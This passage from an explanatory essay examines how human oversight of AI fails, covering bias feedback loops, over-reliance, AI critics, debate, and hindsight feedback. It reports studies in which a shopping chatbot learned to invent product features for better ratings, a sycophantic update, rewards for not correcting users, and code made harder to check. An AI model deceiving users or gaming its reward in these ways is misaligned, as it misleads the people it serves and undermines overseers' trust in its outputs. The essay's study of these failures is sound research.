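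A driver may also fail to take over because he noticed the danger too late or expected the car to brake. An eye-tracking camera could help a developer discard data from stretches when the driver wasn't watching, but the monitors in both fatal BlueCruise crashes classified the drivers as attentive. Takeovers are ambiguous too. A driver may take the wheel because he has changed his mind about the route, or press the accelerator because he wants to go faster. Even a justified takeover comes some time after the mistake that made it necessary, so a learner that labels the last action before the takeover as the mistake may label the wrong one.

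Car makers have published little about how they deal with this. At an investor event in 2019, Tesla described training a network on the paths its customers had steered and using drivers' interventions as one way to find situations its software handled badly. Comma.ai states in its openpilot documentation that the software uploads driving data by default and that the company uses the data to train better models. These statements show that customers' driving reaches the training data, but not whether either company treats an uneventful stretch as approval.

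### A bias that grows between people and a model

Besides letting a system's errors through, people who use it may also start to judge cases differently before they see its answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in experiments with 1,401 people.

In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. On new sets, half of which were again more sad, the network chose "sad" 65% of the time.

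The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If a learner can find no pattern in the labels except that 53% are "sad", its most accurate policy is to answer "sad" every time. The researchers confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53% of them "sad", after which it chose "sad" for every set. When they gave it accurate labels with the same small bias, the bias did not grow.

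A new group of people then judged 300 sets each. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's shifted toward "sad", from 49.9% before they started working with the network to 61% in the last block of trials with it.

When people replaced the network in the same procedure, participants' bias did not grow. When participants worked with the network but believed it was another person, their bias grew, though by less. Glickman and Sharot conclude that both the network's consistent bias and people's beliefs about AI contributed to the growth.

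The researchers did not train a second network on answers from people influenced by the first, so they did not show the bias growing from one version to the next. Judging faces in half a second also differs from reading a scan, for which a doctor has training and more time. The effect depends on the system's bias, since people who worked with an accurate system became more accurate.

### Evidence from deployed systems

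In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* reported that researchers had observed such loops in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. The hospital studies described above do little to change this, because they used real patients' records but had a computer alter the labels.

Parts of the loop are better documented. Mammogram readers miss more of the cancers that an AI has left unmarked, and the effects of treatment can mislead a model trained on real patient records. Adam and colleagues' 2020 paper mentions a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The usual explanation is that hospitals gave these patients more intensive care. In that case, doctors' own judgement of the danger changed the outcomes, rather than an AI's warning.

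The evidence from policing is also partly theoretical. Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved in 2018 that if police send patrols only where patrols have discovered crime, every patrol will eventually go to the district that started with slightly more crime. A similar effect has been observed in house prices. Adam and colleagues (2022) cite an analysis which found that price estimates on Zillow, an American property website, amplified errors, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate.

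OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a documented case of users' reactions being used to train a deployed chat assistant, though the company did not isolate their effect. There seems to be no published case of driving software getting worse because inattentive drivers didn't correct its errors. That is weak reassurance, since outsiders can't see the data, and the usual measure, how often drivers take over, would improve even as the software got worse.

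### Keeping the records usable

The most direct safeguard is to have specialists relabel cases without seeing the AI's output, but this is expensive when the disease is rare. Suppose the 1,000 sick patients in the first example were among 100,000 people, and the model raised no false alarms. After review by the clinicians who relied on the model, 80 sick patients would remain among the 99,080 people recorded as healthy. If specialists re-examined 5,000 of these people at random, they would expect to find about four of the sick patients. Choosing more cases with borderline scores would probably find more, but would tend to leave out patients the model had confidently misclassified.

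A hospital can also withhold the AI's advice from a random share of cases. Clinicians then judge those cases on their own, which gives the developer labels that the advice has not directly influenced. However, patients who would have benefited from the advice go without it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to work with or without a model. These trials can also show whether patients do better with the model, but they can take years.

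Where withholding advice is impractical, Adam and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that clinicians record their opinion just before and just after seeing the prediction, for a random sample of patients. The difference shows how much each prediction influenced them. However, the experiment with faces suggests that people who have worked with a biased system for long enough may bring its bias to their first opinion. Someone who rarely used the system would therefore be a better source of labels than a regular user who wasn't shown the prediction.

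All of this depends on knowing what the person saw. A useful record would include the system's version and output, whether the output appeared on the screen, whether the person had already formed a judgement, and what they did next. Vaid and colleagues call for hospitals to start tracking how and when clinicians act on predictions immediately, because altered outcomes stay in patients' files permanently. With such records, a developer can tell a false alarm from a death that doctors prevented. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis, since only those patients can show that the prognosis was wrong.

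Records don't repair the data by themselves. Adam and colleagues got good results in their 2020 simulation by dropping every new patient the model had predicted would die, since only those labels could be wrong. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, dropping the patients whose care a warning had changed did not fully restore performance, and it removed many of the sickest patients from the data. Neither method would help with the 80 missed patients in the first example. Their false labels are mixed in with the labels of everyone else the model did not flag, and dropping all of those patients would leave almost no healthy patients to learn from.

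## Attempts to improve people's judgement and reliance

Some remedies try to improve the judgement of the person who takes an AI system's advice or rates its replies. Others include penalising a model for agreeing with false beliefs, fitting a stricter driver monitor in a car, and paying specialists for independent labels of hospital data. Attempts to improve judgement succeed if people get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but many only make people accept more outputs, or fewer, regardless of whether they are right.

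Making people less likely to accept advice in general can do harm. In the earlier example of 100 cases, only the system was right in 24 and only the person was right in 14. If a warning makes the person 10 percentage points less likely to accept advice, whether good or bad, they keep 1.4 more of their own right answers on average but lose 2.4 of the system's. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would miss that larger loss and call the warning a success.

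### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations should help people spot an AI's mistakes, since a bad reason may reveal a wrong answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer.

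On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and the exam, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

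The researchers also tried showing people the argument for the AI's second-choice answer when its confidence was low. People then agreed less with doubtful answers, but their final accuracy did not rise, since they could doubt an answer without knowing the correct one.

Earlier studies had found that explanations help, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their scores, even a persuasive explanation that contains no information.

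Everyone who had the AI's help in the 2020 experiment also saw its confidence, so the results can't isolate the effect of showing it. Confidence is useful only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right in 80% of cases and reports 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its user learns nothing about which answers to doubt. The physicians scored 7.6 points higher with reliability signals, which shows that a good signal can help. But Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models don't yet express uncertainty reliably.

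### Making people decide first

People may ignore explanations because reading them takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's advice. One required people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only on request, and a third made people wait 30 seconds for it. They compared these with two designs that immediately showed the suggestion with an explanation, one of which also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low.

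The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

| Help | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – | 42% |
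| Advice shown at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Designs that force thought | 27% | 48% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, designs that forced people to think raised their success rate more than threefold, but these people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the averages imply that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% instead of 72%. On these rough figures, the forcing designs raise accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one for the designs to be worth using.

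Results did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the experiment supports them as a group but doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. Adding the confidence figure to an explanation made no significant difference either. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, their rate of fully correct replacements rose from 2% to 11%, while the rise for other people, from 3% to 6%, could easily be due to chance.

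### Paying for independent judgement

If people defer because checking takes effort, an employer can pay them for that effort. Holstein and colleagues calculate that the bonus for each right answer a person works out alone should equal the value she puts on her effort divided by her chance of being right. For the clerk who values the effort of a proper check at 20p and is right 90% of the time, that is about 22p. Checking is then worth 80p per invoice to her, compared with 70p for accepting the advice. Over 1,000 invoices, the bonuses cost her employer £200 and prevent 50 mistakes that would have cost £2,500.

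The researchers tested two bonuses in their experiment with distorted pictures, each on a group of 60 people. Both groups earned 3p for a right answer instead of the ordinary 6p. The flat bonus added 3p for every right answer that people chose to work out themselves. The targeted bonus added 6p, but only for pictures on which the AI's confidence was low.

| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
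|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance, including on pictures where the AI outperforms people. With the flat bonus, people chose to work a picture out and then gave the AI's answer anyway 45% of the time, compared with 17% under ordinary pay. Some must have agreed with the AI, but others told the researchers they did it for the money.

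The evidence that the targeted bonus improved judgement is weak, although the bonus looks better. Its overall gain of one percentage point is 0.09 standard deviations, which is normally far too small to detect with two groups of 60. The reported statistical significance therefore probably depends heavily on how the analysis weighted participants. The targeted group also worked more slowly. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 right answers per person in the five minutes, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay.

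### When people with AI beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23 (uncertainty range 0.07 to 0.39), than whichever of the two did better alone. The result depended on the task and on who was better at it:

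| Kind of experiment | People with AI compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| People chose between set options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People alone outperformed the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone outperformed people | −0.54 |

One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. For bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. For fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Arithmetic must play a part too, as in the earlier example of a system that was right 95% of the time. Across the experiments, neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a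 significant difference.

*Confirmation bias* notes that the experiments from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, which suggested that the loss was disappearing. An October 2026 update suggests that it persists. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

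The estimated shortfall is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies test the AI alone. Using the better of two noisy scores also makes the benchmark slightly too high. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, the update found the earlier pattern again in an almost entirely different set of studies. Results were better where people and AI handled separate parts of the work, though other features of those experiments may explain this.

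Some studies use the word "synergy" for a weaker result, an improvement over people working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people did 16–24 percentage points better with AI than without it. The gains extended to questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so people were doing more than copying its answers.

### AI critics and debates

Raters face the same problem when one AI helps them judge another's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. To know where the mistakes were, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe them. The critic caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

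In a test on ChatGPT's own bugs, reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than reviewers without help, but no more complete than the critic's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's, so the reviewers were rejecting some of its bad advice.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When second raters reviewed the answers it flagged, along with its comments, they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters working without a critic. This comparison makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its comments may have persuaded some raters of problems that weren't serious.

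McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the improved ratings to see whether it would write better code. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones, which could make training worse.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each model will expose the other's false claims. Most early tests used questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) summarise the results as mixed, with debate helping mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

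### A test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues ran a much broader test of whether AI help improves human oversight. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts and spotting lies by a language model, sabotage by an AI agent and unsafe plans. The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people had errors to correct.

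They tested two kinds of help. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's. The table includes some figures calculated from the published ones:

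| | Three possible answers from Sonnet | Question split into parts by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Raters without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Raters with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Raters right when the model was wrong, without and with help | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Raters right when the model was right, without and with help | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
| Score if someone always picked the right answer when rater or model had it, without and with help | 78.0% → 72.4% | 76.6% → 71.4% |

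Raters with Sonnet's help did worse than Sonnet alone, and those with Gemini's help did about one point better than Gemini alone. Both groups became more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, as would happen if they accepted the model's answers more often in general. On detailed unsafe plans, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

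The designs did not work as the researchers had hoped. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the screen, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in the lie-spotting dataset and 16% in a dataset about which of two replies someone preferred. In the largest dataset, about cultural facts, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

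The effect of help also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups differently. Sonnet's help lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions, perhaps partly because the version that helped raters could not search the web, unlike the version the researchers tested alone.

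They also tried having raters answer without help, then choosing between the rater's answer and the model's, mostly by comparing confidence. Across 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of help and confidence measure, even the rule that did best on the test data averaged 0.3 points below the rater or the model alone, whichever was better. Sonnet's stated confidence didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough to identify the questions that the rater could answer better. When a right answer and a wrong one were paired at random, its confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

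The raters in the different conditions came from separate recruitment rounds, and the researchers can't show that they assigned raters to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the study can't show which kind is better. But useful corrections fell by a large amount with both kinds.

### Shared errors in the training data

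Developers might use AI help to get better ratings and train the next model on them. Suppose they did this with 1,000 questions like those in the study. Sonnet gets 347 of them wrong:

| | Raters without help | Raters with Sonnet's help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels where Sonnet is also wrong | 220 | 276 |
| Wrong labels where Sonnet is right | 155 | 107 |
| All wrong labels | 375 | 383 |

The total hardly changes, but the share of wrong labels that match Sonnet's errors rises from 59% to 72%. A developer who compared the labels with Sonnet's answers would see more agreement and might conclude that the ratings had improved. If the next model shares Sonnet's weaknesses, the labels will correct fewer of its mistakes and may reinforce the rest.

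Using a different model as the helper should reduce the overlap in errors but not remove it. In the same study, Sonnet's errors correlated more closely with Gemini's (0.60) than either model's did with people's (0.41). Another option is to show raters evidence without the model's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which raters relied more appropriately on a model's search results when they didn't see its answer.

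### Feedback after the consequences

A rater or user can also judge better by waiting to see what happens. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this hindsight feedback. In their main setting, a chatbot that can see each product's features advises shoppers who can't. A shopper might want, for example, a television with 8K resolution. If she rates the conversation right away, she rewards the chatbot for raising her hopes. If she rates it after learning what she bought, raising false hopes no longer improves the chatbot's rating.

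Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulated them. A larger language model played the shopper, decided what to buy, learned something about the outcome and then gave feedback. An inaccurate simulation can still be useful, as long as the chatbot's words can't change the simulated outcome of a given purchase.

With immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways:

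| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. However, an AI judge supplied all the training feedback, and the human study covered only ten shopping scenarios.

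Shopping is also an easy case for hindsight, because a buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution. People in the study who bought nothing got no further information, so someone whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase could not give it a lower rating for the mistake. Hindsight helps even less if the advice has changed what the person believes or wants, as with the Claude users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and still approved of the conversation.

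### Replacing people with AI judges or automatic checks

If human judgement is the weak point, developers can replace human raters with AI judges. An AI judge isn't pressed for time, has no personal stake in the answer, and can read a whole log when a person would read only the summary. Automatic checks remove more human error, since a confident tone can't change the result of a test on code.

People still decide what the judge or the test should reward. The grading instructions for "social harmony" required an AI judge to reward replies that avoided correcting users. In the experiment that made code harder for people to check, the reward came from a shallow automatic test. In both cases, the fault was in the rule for giving rewards, and nobody misjudged an answer during training.

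An AI judge can also inherit bias from human raters. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic on contractors' ratings of its comments, using a reward model trained partly on ordinary ChatGPT ratings. If those raters favoured confident wording, the critic may have learned to use it. An AI judge's bias would also be more consistent than the biases of a thousand different raters.

AI judges may also miss the mistakes of the model being trained. On the October 2026 study's test questions, someone who always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or Gemini had it would score 74.9%. Pairing either model with people instead would give 78–79%. An AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for a person on questions where models tend to make the same mistakes. However, people lose much of their advantage once they have seen the AI's answer.

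Having people insert bugs into code may be a better use of their time. A programmer who plants a bug knows where it is, so she can tell whether a critic has found it without searching for it herself. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more about which critique was best when they had a description of the bug. But planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so a critic that finds planted bugs may still miss those mistakes.

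### Time, annoyance and disuse

Most of these remedies slow people down. Someone who makes 100 decisions a day would spend 50 minutes waiting if each suggestion were delayed by 30 seconds. The extra time may also bring little benefit, since Shi and colleagues found that large increases in time per question did not consistently improve accuracy.

People may also dislike the designs that protect them from over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants considered the forcing designs more complex, and that people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the design its users liked most would therefore tend to choose one that encourages over-reliance. But if a design annoys people so much that they stop using the system, they also lose its good advice. In a hospital where an AI finds more cancers than doctors do alone,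 disuse could lead to more deaths than the over-reliance the design was meant to prevent.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest saving people's attention for actions that need their judgement, and letting an AI agent finish a unit of work before asking someone to review it as a whole. They also propose planting known errors in the agent's output, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or a different task. However, testing reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to punish tired reviewers instead of reducing their workload.

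Asking people to check carefully only when the AI's confidence is low would save most of the time spent checking, and is roughly how the targeted bonus worked. But this rule misses the AI's confident errors, which people are probably least likely to question on their own.
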